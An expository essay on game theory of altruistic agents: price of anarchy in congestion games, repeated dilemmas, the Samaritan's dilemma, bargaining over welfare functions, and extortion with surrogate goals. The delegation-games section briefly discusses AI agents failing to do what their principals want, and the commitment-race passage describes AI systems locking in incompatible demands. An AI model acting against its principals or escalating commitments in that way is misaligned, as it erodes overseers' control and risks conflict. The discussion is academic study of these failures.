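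Selfishness helps here because it makes the bad outcome unstable. An agent that weighs the harm its moves do to others is willing to make fewer moves, so more outcomes, both good and bad, can be equilibria. This is why the price of anarchy and the price of stability can move in opposite directions.

If two of the three agents could agree to go home together, the total would drop to 21. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, study agents with α = 1 who can change their choices in groups of up to k, and find that the price of anarchy falls as k grows. When agents can only change their choices one at a time, they report that even the best choice of objective leaves the price of anarchy at about 2.01. A designer whose agents already share a goal may therefore gain more by letting them plan together than by adjusting the goal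 further.

Splitting fixed costs makes the problem worse. Suppose ten agents share equally in the cost of a facility that costs 1,000, when another that would serve all of them costs 1. A selfish agent would switch and pay 1 instead of 100. An agent with α = 1 stays, because the other nine would still pay the full 1,000 and its departure would add 1 to the total. This holds however expensive the first facility is, so the price of anarchy has no limit when α = 1. Chen and colleagues show that for n agents with α below 1 it is n/(1 − α). The last row of the first table shows that the best equilibrium improves with concern, but someone has to organise the move to it.

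### Too much concern, or concern for only some

Agents who care more about others than about themselves can do badly even in their best equilibrium. Suppose two drivers can each take a shared street, which takes one hour for every driver on it, or a private track, which takes 100 hours. If both take the street, their total is 4 hours. But a driver who cares only about the other will take the track, spending 100 hours to save the other driver one. The best equilibrium therefore has one driver on the street and one on a track, for a total of 101 hours, and the worst has both on their tracks, for a total of 200. Both totals grow without limit as the tracks get longer. These drivers correspond to Bilò's v = 1, which gives an agent's own cost no weight. This differs from α = 1, where the best equilibrium always minimizes total cost.

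Concern for only part of the group can also cause problems. Bilò lets each agent care about some agents and not others, though never more than about itself, and finds that the price of anarchy for linear delays can reach 17/3, or about 5.7. This holds even when all concern is mutual and each agent counts another's delay either in full or not at all, as with friends and strangers. If concern is one-sided, three agents may have no pure-strategy equilibrium, so whatever they choose, at least one of them wants to switch.

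### Altruistic and selfish traffic together

Designers of automated cars can choose what their cars maximise, but human drivers will share the roads with them. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies traffic in which some drivers have α = 1 and the rest are selfish. Each driver is again too small to matter individually, a setting in which uniform concern always helps.

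The analysis covers series-parallel networks, built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side, with delays that rise with traffic at a constant or growing rate. Brown divides the total delay of mixed traffic by the total delay on the same network if everyone were selfish. For linear delays, this ratio can reach 1.5 when half of the traffic is altruistic, and its maximum falls steadily to 1 as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. Replacing selfish drivers with altruists can thus do more damage than selfishness itself, since selfish drivers' total delay is at most 4/3 of the minimum when delays are linear. Steeper delays allow more harm, and the ratio can reach 1 + p/2 if delay grows with the p-th power of traffic.

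Three parallel roads are enough to produce the worst case:

| Road | Travel time | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| North | 2 hours | everyone |
| Middle | 2x hours, for a share x of all traffic | everyone |
| South | 1 hour | only half of the drivers |

If everyone is selfish, the drivers who cannot use the South road take the Middle road, the others take the South road, and every trip takes an hour. If the drivers without access to the South road are altruists instead, each of them counts the Middle road as one hour of their own time plus one hour of delay to others. That makes it no better than the North road, which takes two hours, so they are willing to take the North road. The selfish drivers can then move from the South road to the Middle road until it again takes an hour. They gain nothing, the altruists now need two hours, and the average rises from 1 hour to 1.5.

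With exactly these numbers the altruists are indifferent, so they might also stay on the Middle road. If the North road took 1.9 hours, the bad outcome would be the only equilibrium, with an average of 1.45 hours. The altruists make traffic worse because each one judges a detour as if everyone else would stay put, but selfish drivers fill the space. If the selfish half also became altruists, the minimum of one hour would again be an equilibrium. Brown points out that congestion tolls carry the same risk when some drivers ignore them.

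This example depends on altruists having fewer roads to choose from. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that making more drivers altruistic never increases total delay in a series-parallel network if all drivers have access to the same routes and can combine the roads into every possible route. The second condition excludes networks that imitate Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes everyone's journey longer. In one of their counterexamples, all drivers have the same routes, but nobody can continue from one particular road onto another, and making half of the drivers altruistic raises the total delay from 4 to 5. A ban on certain turns could create this situation in a real city, and a rule keeping automated taxis off some streets would break the first condition.

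*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a numerical example on a six-road version of Braess's network, in which altruistic automated cars can end up on a direct road that selfish drivers would avoid. With only 2% of the traffic automated, making that road slower increased total travel time because the cars sent along it took longer.

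Mixed groups of larger agents are less well understood. For linear delays and any mixture of weights between 0 and 1, Bilò's results imply a price of anarchy of at most 4, compared with 2.5 if everyone is selfish and 3 if everyone has α = 1. At the time, nobody had shown that a mixture could reach 4.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Each of these ratios describes the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a class, and the worst game changes with α, so the ratios don't predict what will happen in a particular network. In the example with borrowed machines, the total can be three times the minimum if the agents have α = 1, but selfish agents who settle on definite choices always reach the minimum. On Pigou's two roads, agents with α = 1 do better than selfish agents. A rise in the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 3 therefore doesn't mean that concern for others makes outcomes worse on average,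 or even in most games.

The worst equilibrium may also be one that agents rarely reach or soon leave. Chen and colleagues cite a result by the economist Igal Milchtaich that greater concern can lower a group's total payoff only when the equilibria involved are unstable in a technical sense. In 2014 they knew of no systematic real-world study of the question.

Evidence from traffic suggests that selfish drivers often do little harm. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020) note that empirical studies of real road networks find a price of anarchy close to 1 when traffic is either light or heavy. They also prove that in some networks with only three roads, the ratio stays clearly above 1 at every level of traffic. Where the ratio is close to 1, concern for others can improve outcomes only slightly. It could still make them worse, because Brown's mixed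 traffic can be much less efficient than selfish traffic on the same roads.

Mixed traffic does better in simulations on real street maps than in the worst cases. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) replaced some of the human drivers in Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France, with automated cars. A parameter β set how much weight the cars' objective gave to the rest of the traffic. When the cars were selfish (β = 0), they travelled faster than the humans they had replaced, but the remaining humans' journeys became longer, whatever the share of automated cars. With a small positive β, human journeys were shorter than with selfish cars, and the automated cars' own journeys were slightly shorter too. Larger values, such as 0.5 in either town, helped the humans further but slowed the automated cars. An operator that cares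 only about its own fleet's travel times would therefore have a reason to choose a small positive β, but not one as large as human drivers would want.

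## Theory of repeated dealings: weaker threats and exploited generosity

Two agents who meet only once can't punish each other afterwards, so they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only if they care enough about each other or have a binding contract. Agents who will meet again can also threaten to stop cooperating, which can be enough to make even selfish agents cooperate. Caring about each other can then make cooperation easier or harder, because an agent who cares about its partner is less tempted to cheat but may also be reluctant to punish a partner who does.

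### How threats keep selfish agents cooperating

A threat of future punishment works only if players care about future payoffs. The discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) instead interprets δ as the probability that the interaction continues after each round. The average number of further rounds is then δ/(1 − δ), which is one at δ = 0.5 and nine at δ = 0.9.

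The simplest threat is a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Suppose two selfish players use it in the standard dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, and then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Defecting doesn't pay if the gain is no larger than the loss per round times the expected number of further rounds. This rearranges to

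δ ≥ gain / (gain + loss per later round)

Here that is 2/4, so selfish players can cooperate indefinitely if there is always at least an even chance of another round.

The threat must also be credible, meaning that the players would want to carry it out. It is credible between selfish players because neither gains by cooperating alone once both expect defection. *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits James Friedman, and later Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, with the general result that sufficiently patient players can reach efficient outcomes through such threats. Many other equilibria are possible, however, including permanent defection. Selfish players who know which round is the last will defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Cooperation can survive most of a long game if each player suspects that the other might be a habitual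 cooperator, because both then gain by keeping up that reputation until near the end.

### Less temptation, milder punishment

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals. Altruists also still treat each other fairly well after they stop cooperating, so they have less to fear from a breakdown. But they are less tempted to cheat in the first place, so the net effect can go either way. The same effects apply to companies that own shares in one another and collude to keep prices high.

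In Bernheim and Stark's example, two people each own one unit of a different good and decide how much of it to keep. A person's payoff is the fourth root of the product of the amount kept and the amount received, so a mixture of the two goods is much better than either alone. If both give away half, each gets 0.71. Nobody can keep more than 99%, and two selfish people who meet only once both keep that much and get 0.32. People who care somewhat about each other keep less. If either person cheats on an equal split, the punishment is that both switch permanently to the amounts they would keep in a single meeting.

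Alger and Weibull restate the example in terms of α. Their formulas give these results, with gains and losses measured by each person's objective:

| α | Payoff without cooperation | Gain from cheating once | Loss per later round | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.132 | 0.392 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.092 | 0.188 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.065 | 0.116 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.39 |
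| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

Raising α from 0 to 0.1 cuts the temptation to cheat by about 30% but the punishment by more than half, so the pair needs to be more patient (a higher δ). Alger and Weibull write that α = 1/9 raises the required δ by 40%, but their formula gives about a third. The required δ levels off near 0.4, then disappears at α = 1, where neither player wants to cheat.

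A pair that needs a higher δ to sustain cooperation may still do nearly as well as a selfish pair. Suppose δ is 0.3. The selfish pair can sustain the equal split and gets 0.71 each. A pair with α = 0.1 can't sustain it with this threat and gets 0.54, or 24% less. A pair with α = 0.5 can't sustain it either, but gets 0.69, only 3% less. Nearly all the loss therefore occurs at low levels of concern. Stark later used an analogy to bread dough to make a similar point, that if altruism has to rise gradually, a group may have to get worse off before it gets better off.

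### Grim trigger between caring players

In the standard dilemma, by contrast, raising α from 0 to 0.2 reduces the gain from defecting on a cooperator from 2 to 1.4. It also increases the loss in each later round from 2 to 2.4, because the player now counts the harm that mutual defection does to the partner. The minimum δ needed to sustain cooperation therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.37.

This works only up to α = 1/4. Above that, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so the threat to defect for ever isn't credible, however patient the players are. From α = 2/3 upwards, they need no threat. Between these two values, grim trigger fails completely, although it works for selfish players. Alger and Weibull derive this gap and illustrate it with payoffs exactly twice ours.

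Not every prisoner's dilemma has such a gap. In another of their examples, with T = 10, R = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, the two thresholds come in the opposite order. Players no longer need to punish once α reaches 1/4, but they remain willing to until it reaches 2/3. The necessary δ falls from 0.33 for selfish players to 0.21 at α = 0.1 and to zero at α = 1/4, so greater concern makes cooperation easier to sustain until punishment is no longer needed.

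Moralists, who ask what would happen if the other player acted as they do, run into the same problem in the standard dilemma. A moralist facing a defector compares 1 for defecting with 3κ for cooperating, so above κ = 1/3 the moralist prefers to cooperate and the threat to defect is not credible. But the moralist still wants to defect on a cooperator until κ reaches 1/2. With these payoffs, Alger and Weibull's two thresholds therefore leave a gap between 1/3 and 1/2, although they write that moralists avoid the gap in dilemmas of this type.

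### Punishments that single out the defector

Alger and Weibull's result concerns only grim trigger. We can calculate what some other strategies would do, starting with α = ½. Suppose that after a defection, the defector must cooperate forever while the other player defects. This is an equilibrium of the single game at α = ½, so the threat is credible. Cheating raises the defector's objective by 0.5 once, then lowers it from 4.5 to 2.5 in every later round, so δ ≥ 0.2 is enough to sustain cooperation.

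The players could also return to the equilibrium of the single game in which both randomise. At α = ½, each then cooperates two times in three. This is a much milder punishment, costing 0.67 a round, and it requires δ ≥ 0.43. Here is how the three punishments compare:

| α | Both defect for ever | Both randomise for ever | Defector gives way for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | not available | not credible |
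| 0.2 | 0.37 | not available | not credible |
| 0.3 | not credible | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | not credible | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | not credible | 0.47 | 0.10 |

If the players use the best punishment available at each α, the δ needed for cooperation falls steadily from 0.5 to zero as α rises from 0 to 2/3, so more concern never makes cooperation harder in this game. If they can punish only by randomising, the δ they need rises from 0.33 just above α = 1/4 towards 0.5 just below α = 2/3, as in Bernheim and Stark's example, but it never exceeds what selfish players need. The two cases differ mainly in whether the punishment falls on the defector alone.

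Bernheim and Stark's result also depends on which punishment is used. Suppose that α = 0.1 in the sharing game, and that anyone who cheats must spend one round keeping only a fifth of their good while the other person keeps 99% of theirs. Both then return to equal shares, and if either refuses to play their part, that person is punished in the same way. This sustains the equal split at δ = 0.2. Selfish people need a δ of at least 0.25 under any punishment, because each can guarantee a payoff of 0.32 by keeping 99%. A pair with α = 0.1 that can organise this punishment therefore needs less patience than a selfish pair, whereas under the original threat it needed more.

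Such punishments require the players to agree on who cheated, which is hard if they can't observe each other's moves reliably. In the dilemma with α = ½, the punisher also does better during the punishment than under cooperation. This gives the punisher a motive to make false accusations, but it also means the punisher has no reason to relent. Povey (2012), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, notes that the harshest punishments often fail once players can renegotiate, because everyone would rather drop the punishment. Two selfish players using grim trigger face this temptation. Laboratory experiments on repeated games can show which punishments people actually use.

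### When even the best punishment fails

Better punishments don't always sustain cooperation. Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, imagines islanders who drink beer in adjoining gardens. One at a time, each finishes a bottle and either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A thrown bottle lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1, while the walk lowers the drinker's by between 0 and 1, so throwing always reduces the total payoff more than walking does. The islanders can threaten that if anyone throws a bottle, everyone who finishes later will throw theirs into the culprit's garden.

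Povey separates three effects of concern for others:

- The temptation effect is that caring islanders are less inclined to throw.
- The willingness effect is that they are less inclined to punish.
- The severity effect is that a punishment hurts them less if others benefit from it, as when a court spends the revenue from a fine on other people. A culprit with some concern for the neighbours takes a little comfort from the walks they save.

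If walking costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most tempted islander gains 1 − α by throwing. The culprit then loses 1 − α/2 a round, since each later thrower saves a walk worth ½ on average. The earlier rule gives δ ≥ (1 − α)/(2 − 1.5α), which is 0.5 for selfish islanders. The rule applies only if everyone is willing to punish, even those next to the bin, who gain nothing by throwing. The threat of becoming the next target is enough to persuade them as long as α is no greater than δ.

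Povey finds that the best level of concern is α = 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.42, which keeps the island clean for any δ above the same number. Both more and less concern can be harmful. At δ = 0.45, for instance, the formulas imply that the islanders can prevent all littering only if α is between about 0.31 and 0.50. Povey also proves that however patient the islanders are, they cannot prevent all littering at some values of α just below 1, because they are still slightly tempted to litter but the threat against them has almost disappeared.

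Povey argues that the resulting losses will often be more than negligible. In the evenly spread case, however, they are small when α is high, because islanders then throw only when the walk costs them more than α. Too much concern rules out the perfect outcome here, but with α = 0.8 and no threats, the average waste is only 0.02 a round, compared with 0.5 for selfish islanders who face no threats.

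Threats are also harder to use in large groups. Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, points out that members of a large group have trouble monitoring one another, and that a threat to stop cooperating with everyone to punish one defector is less credible. Courts and police can punish individuals instead, but somebody has to create and run them for the common good, which is itself a social dilemma. Povey concludes that even a society that relies mainly on punishment needs some altruism.

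### A caring agent with a selfish partner

So far both players have had the same α. In a single round of the standard dilemma, a selfish agent exploits an agent with α = ½. If the two play repeatedly, the exploitation can continue forever, with the selfish agent getting 5 a round and the other getting 0.

In repeated dealings, the caring agent can avoid being exploited if it can commit itself to a rule, or if both agents expect the rule to hold. Suppose that after any defection, both agents defect for two rounds and then return to cooperation, and that the two rounds start again if either agent cooperates during them. A selfish agent that cheats gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so it cooperates if δ is at least 0.62. The caring agent could raise its objective by 1 by cooperating in the first round of punishment, but this would delay the return to cooperation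 and lower its objective by 3 two rounds later. It therefore keeps defecting during the punishment if δ is at least 0.58. Both agents follow the rule if δ is at least 0.62.

An agent with α = 1 finds it harder to be firm. It gains 3 by relenting and loses 4 from the delay, so it stays firm only if δ ≥ 0.87. This suggests that a generous agent can protect itself if it is patient and if being soft on a defector has consequences of its own. But it won't necessarily do so, because the exploitative equilibrium still exists at every δ. The selfish agent prefers that equilibrium, where it gets 5 a round instead of 3, so if it doubts the other agent's resolve, it has good reason to test it.

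### Relying on help

People can also exploit a generous partner without breaking any agreement, by putting themselves in need of help. The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. Someone who can't bear to leave others in trouble gives them less reason to avoid it. Threatening to withhold help would encourage them to take care, but they know the Samaritan will help anyway.

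Saving for old age is a standard example. Ann has $60 to divide between now and her old age, and Bea will have $60 when Ann is old. Each person's payoff in a period is the logarithm of what she spends. Ann's total payoff is the sum of two logarithms, so her plans can be ranked by the product of the two amounts she spends. On her own, she would divide the money evenly, saving $30 and scoring 30 × 30 = 900. Ann is selfish, while Bea has α = ½ towards her.

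If Ann reaches old age with less than $30, Bea tops her up until Ann has half as much to spend as Bea. Each extra dollar Ann saves then adds only 33 cents to what she can spend, because Bea gives her 67 cents less. Ann knows this, so she saves nothing. The table compares this outcome with the results of two promises Bea might make in advance. Bea's score is her own spending multiplied by the square root of Ann's score, because her α is ½.

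| What Bea does | Ann spends now | Ann spends later | Bea spends later | Ann's score | Bea's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps as she sees fit | 60 | 20 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,386 |
| Gives 20, whatever Ann saves | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Gives nothing | 30 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 1,800 |

Bea gives Ann $20 in both of the first two rows. When the gift doesn't depend on Ann's savings, Ann spreads her spending evenly and both of them are better off. Bea would do best by her own objective if she could commit to giving nothing, but when the time came, she would give anyway. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* adds that an altruist may take otherwise undesirable actions to discourage exploitation. Bea might, for example, put her money into something she can't easily sell.

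If Ann cares somewhat about Bea, the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear. When both have α = ½, Ann saves 12, still well short of 30. Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull analysed this kind of under-saving in 1988. According to Alger and Weibull's summary of the result, even altruists exploit each other's altruism to some extent, and everyone would benefit from a commitment not to help. In the example, the problem disappears only when both have α = 1. Ann then saves 20 and everyone spends 40 in each period, because Ann and Bea now have the same objective.

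### When one caring person is enough

Becker reached a much more hopeful conclusion about families. According to his rotten kid theorem, one caring member who gives money to the others can lead the whole family to act in its joint interest, even if the others are entirely selfish.

Suppose a parent with α = ½ has $90 and a selfish child has $10. With the same logarithmic payoffs as before, the parent gives the child enough to leave it with a third of their combined money, or $33.33. Now suppose the child can gain $5 by doing something that costs the parent $10. If it does, their combined money falls to $95 and the child ends up with a third of that, $31.67. The child therefore refuses, as it would if it had α = 1, even though it is selfish and the parent's own α is only ½. For the same reason, selfish siblings don't harm one another, provided that the parent gives something to each of them.

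The outcome depends on who moves first. If the parent hands over the money before the child acts, the child takes the extra $5 as well. In the savings example, however, Bea does better by fixing her gift before Ann decides. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2006) sets out when each order gives the altruist the outcome she likes best. She can get it by moving first only if a selfish person's choice, at the margin, affects nobody else's payoff. Ann's saving meets this condition once Bea has fixed her gift, but the child's choice does not, because the child can take money at the parent's expense.

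Moving last works only if selfish people can't manipulate what Dijkstra calls the price of their own payoff, which is how much the altruist must give up to make them better off. Ann can lower this price by reaching old age with nothing, because each dollar from Bea then does her a great deal of good. That makes Bea willing to give more. The rotten child can't change the price because it can affect only how much money the family has.

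Theodore Bergstrom identified the underlying condition in 1989. The theorem needs transferable utility, which means that the altruist can shift payoff from one person to another at a fixed rate, whatever anyone does. A selfish action can then change the total but not that rate. Effort is a common reason this condition fails. Suppose the child could earn an extra $30 for the family, and would find the work worthwhile for $15 but not for $10. If being tired doesn't change how much the child values another dollar, the parent still gives the child a third of the total. The child's share rises by only $10, so the child stays at home.

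An earlier version of the paper, Dijkstra (2002), adds that when an altruist moves last and does not get her preferred outcome, the result is also inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. A parent whose child can both harm the family and save has no single good time to give, because waiting discourages the child from harming the family but also from saving, and giving early has the opposite effects.

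## Theory of bargaining: agents who care about welfare but disagree about it

When Ann and Bea each had α = 1, they both wanted the highest total, so they had nothing to disagree about. Agents who care about everyone can still disagree, though, because there is more than one reasonable way to combine payoffs. One may want the highest total, while another wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible.

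### Sum, minimum and product

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate the problem with a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, the game in which two friends want to attend a concert together:

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

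Three common welfare functions lead to three different recommendations. The friends can also toss a fair coin to decide where to go, which gives A an expected payoff of 3 and B 1.5.

| Welfare function | Bach | Stravinsky | Coin toss | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Bach |
| Minimum payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Stravinsky |
| Product of gains | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | coin toss |

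A player's gain is its payoff minus what it would get if the two failed to agree, which is 0 here. In 1950, John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two players' gains.

Suppose A maximises the sum and B maximises the minimum. A goes to Bach, B goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0, the worst result by all three standards. They also miss each other if A maximises the minimum and B maximises the sum, even though each then goes to the concert that is better for the other, so selfishness isn't the cause.

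Either agent would give way if it knew the other would not, since any joint outing scores above 0 on both measures. They fail to go out together only if each has to choose, or has already committed, before learning what the other will do.

The sum and the minimum also depend on the units of each agent's payoffs. Suppose we divide A's payoffs by four, which would not change what a selfish A chooses. Bach now gives each friend 1, and Stravinsky gives A 0.5 and B 2. Stravinsky now has the higher sum (2.5 against 2) and Bach has the higher minimum (1 against 0.5), the reverse of before. The coin toss still has the highest product, because dividing A's payoffs by four divides every product by four.

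The weight α has the same weakness as the sum, since α = 1 means equal concern only if the units are comparable. Money is a common unit, but a dollar can matter much more to one person than to another. An agent that maximised total dollars would take $10 from a poor person to give a rich one $11.

### When separately trained agents meet

Stastny and colleagues classify games by how much room they leave for such disputes. In a pure coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, the players only need to match. In a bargaining problem, they also disagree about which of the good outcomes is best. If the problem is symmetric, as with concerts worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss is an obvious solution because it gives both players the same expected payoff without reducing the total. Asymmetric problems are harder. Impartial welfare functions, which ignore which player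 gets which payoff, can still rule out unreasonable demands. For example, none would rank (1, 11) above (15, 10). But they may rank the remaining outcomes differently, as they do with (4, 1) and (2, 2).

To see how this affects learning agents, Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies each built a negotiator. Some were trained with LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how the other will learn. Agents from different LOLA runs cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated concert game, different runs settled on different concerts, so agents paired across runs often failed to coordinate, even though nobody had given them conflicting welfare functions.

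Other agents used a form of tit-for-tat. Each learned to play its part in the best outcome under a particular welfare function, and punished partners who departed from that outcome. One of the games is played on a grid with two kinds of coins. The players can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Each can also collect certain other coins alone. Taking only cooperation coins gives the highest total payoff, but under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the player who gains less can sometimes take an extra coin.

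Stastny and colleagues also built flexible agents that accept both welfare functions. If a flexible agent sees its partner following the other welfare function, it picks again at random between the two instead of punishing. The scores below run from 0, when cooperation fails, to 1, when the outcome is the best possible under at least one of the two functions.

| First player's rule | Second player's rule | Score |
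|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | 0.82 |
| Less inequality | Less inequality | 0.95 |
| Sum | Less inequality | 0.12 |
| Less inequality | Sum | 0.92 |
| Sum | Flexible | 0.69 |
| Flexible | Less inequality | 0.91 |
| Flexible | Flexible | 0.91 |

Different rules caused a breakdown in only one of the two pairings. The breakdown probably starts when the player who gains less takes an extra coin and the other punishes this as cheating. With the rules reversed, the player who gains less never takes extra coins, and the other would tolerate it anyway.

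### The price of flexibility

Flexible agents avoid most breakdowns, but a flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid agent's rule. In the concert game, suppose A's developer can build an agent that insists on Bach or one that accepts either concert, and B's developer can build one that insists on Stravinsky or one that accepts either. Two flexible agents end up at each concert half the time. Ignoring the few rounds they lose while finding a match, the average payoffs are:

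| | B flexible | B insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken between the developers. Each does best by building a rigid agent if the other builds a flexible one, and both get nothing if both build rigid agents.

Stastny and colleagues prove that better engineering cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose A follows a strategy designed for Bach and B follows one designed for Stravinsky, and each strategy is part of an equilibrium. A cannot get more than 2 from this mismatch, because otherwise A would gain by switching to the Bach strategy whenever B played the Stravinsky one, and going to Stravinsky together would not be an equilibrium. Likewise, B cannot get more than 1. The pair can therefore get at most (2, 1), which is no better for either friend than going to a concert together. An agent that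 does better than this with partners who follow other rules must be exploitable by some of them.

### Agents that fail their principals, and agents that fail each other

An agent's welfare function may also differ from what its principal, the person it acts for, wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes failures of control, in which an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, in which agents don't work well together. Both kinds can occur because agents have the wrong objectives or because they lack the ability to pursue the right ones.

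Principals' perfect control over their agents does not guarantee a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that loyally serve selfish principals both defect. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with perfect control, the only equilibrium gives the principals almost none of the welfare they could have had.

Perfect cooperation between agents does not guarantee a good outcome. Two negotiating assistants that care only about closing deals quickly will never argue with each other, but their principals may end up with contracts they dislike. Sourbut and colleagues derive an upper limit on the principals' loss as a sum of several terms. Better cooperation shrinks some of these terms, but the one for the mismatch between agents and their own principals remains even if the agents cooperate perfectly. In simulations with small random games, the principals' average welfare rose with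 individual and collective alignment, and with individual and collective ability.

Agents that rank outcomes as their principals do can still choose badly if they score those outcomes on different scales. Suppose A's agent scores each concert at a quarter of A's real payoff. If the agents maximise the sum of their scores, they will choose Stravinsky, and the principals will get a total of 4 instead of 5. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the outcome will still be efficient, meaning no other choice could help one principal without hurting the other.

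Making an agent care about the other side therefore reduces its principal's control unless the principal shares that concern. This can still be worthwhile. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish principals get 1 each with loyal agents, but 3 each if both agents have α = 0.7. But either principal could then raise its payoff to 5 by secretly switching to a loyal agent.

### Threats against those an agent cares about

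An agent that cares about others can also be extorted through threats to harm them. Suppose an agent values a third party's payoff at half its own (α = ½), and an extortionist threatens to cost that person $100 unless the agent pays. If the agent believes the threat, it will pay up to $50 to prevent the loss. In general, the agent will pay up to αL to prevent a loss of L to someone else, so a selfish agent (α = 0) would pay nothing.

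An agent that also cares about the extortionist will pay more. Suppose carrying out the threat would cost the extortionist $10, and the agent has α = ½ towards both the extortionist and Carol. Refusing lowers the agent's objective by 50 for Carol's loss and 5 for the extortionist's. Paying D dollars lowers it by only D/2, because the agent values each dollar the extortionist receives at 50 cents. The agent will therefore pay up to $110, which is more than the $100 Carol would lose. At α = 1, it will pay any amount.

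According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion works well only if three conditions hold. The extortionist must stand to gain much more than it could lose, the target must lose much less by giving in than it would from the threatened harm, and carrying out the threat must hurt the target much more than the extortionist. A demand for $40 from an agent that cares only about itself and Carol meets these conditions. The extortionist risks $10 to gain $40, so the threat is worth making if more than one target in five gives in. Once a target has refused, though, the extortionist gains nothing by spending the $10 to carry out the threat. It therefore needs a reputation to protect or a binding commitment to make the threat credible.

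A threat can also change which agreement seems fair. Diffractor explains in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that some welfare functions measure gains from a fallback, which depends partly on what each player plans to do if talks fail. In the concert game, suppose B has α = ½ towards Carol and no concern for A, and A commits to reducing Carol's payoff by 2 if the friends fail to agree. This lowers B's fallback from 0 to −1. The product of gains is now 8 for Bach, 6 for Stravinsky and 7.5 for the coin toss, so the recommendation shifts to Bach, A's favourite. The sum of payoffs does not depend on the fallback, so it would recommend Bach with or without the threat.

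### Refusing to give in

One response to threats is to commit never to give in, which removes the reward for making them. Since 1973, the United States has had such a policy towards terrorists who hold Americans hostage. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, finds little evidence that it deters kidnapping. Kidnappers may not know about the policy, or may not believe it, especially because the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. They may also want publicity or a human shield instead of a ransom. Jenkins cites a 2015 study which found that jihadist groups were nearly four times as likely to murder American hostages as other Western hostages, although their hostility to the United States may explain part of the difference.

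There is better evidence that giving in encourages kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to 64–87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. The two findings are compatible. Jenkins reports that kidnappers mostly seize whomever they can, regardless of nationality. If so, a country that refuses to pay helps protect people of every nationality, but its own hostages suffer for it, so governments face a social dilemma.

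Agents can also make incompatible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they total 120%. An agent could avoid pressure from the other side's commitments by refusing to learn about them, but DiGiovanni warns in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that this is risky because the other side may do the same.

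### Surrogate goals

Another approach tries to make threats harmless even when they are carried out. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, proposes giving an agent an additional goal that matters to nobody else, such as preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of hurting a person. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses, nobody gets hurt.

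In Carol's case, the agent could act as if Carol lost $100 whenever the extortionist burned $10 of its own money. The extortionist would be as likely to get paid as if it threatened to harm Carol, and it would lose the same amount if the agent refused, so it would have no reason to object. The two sides don't need to agree on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that even if the extortionist has committed to carrying out its threats and the agent to refusing them, the result is only a cheap and harmless act.

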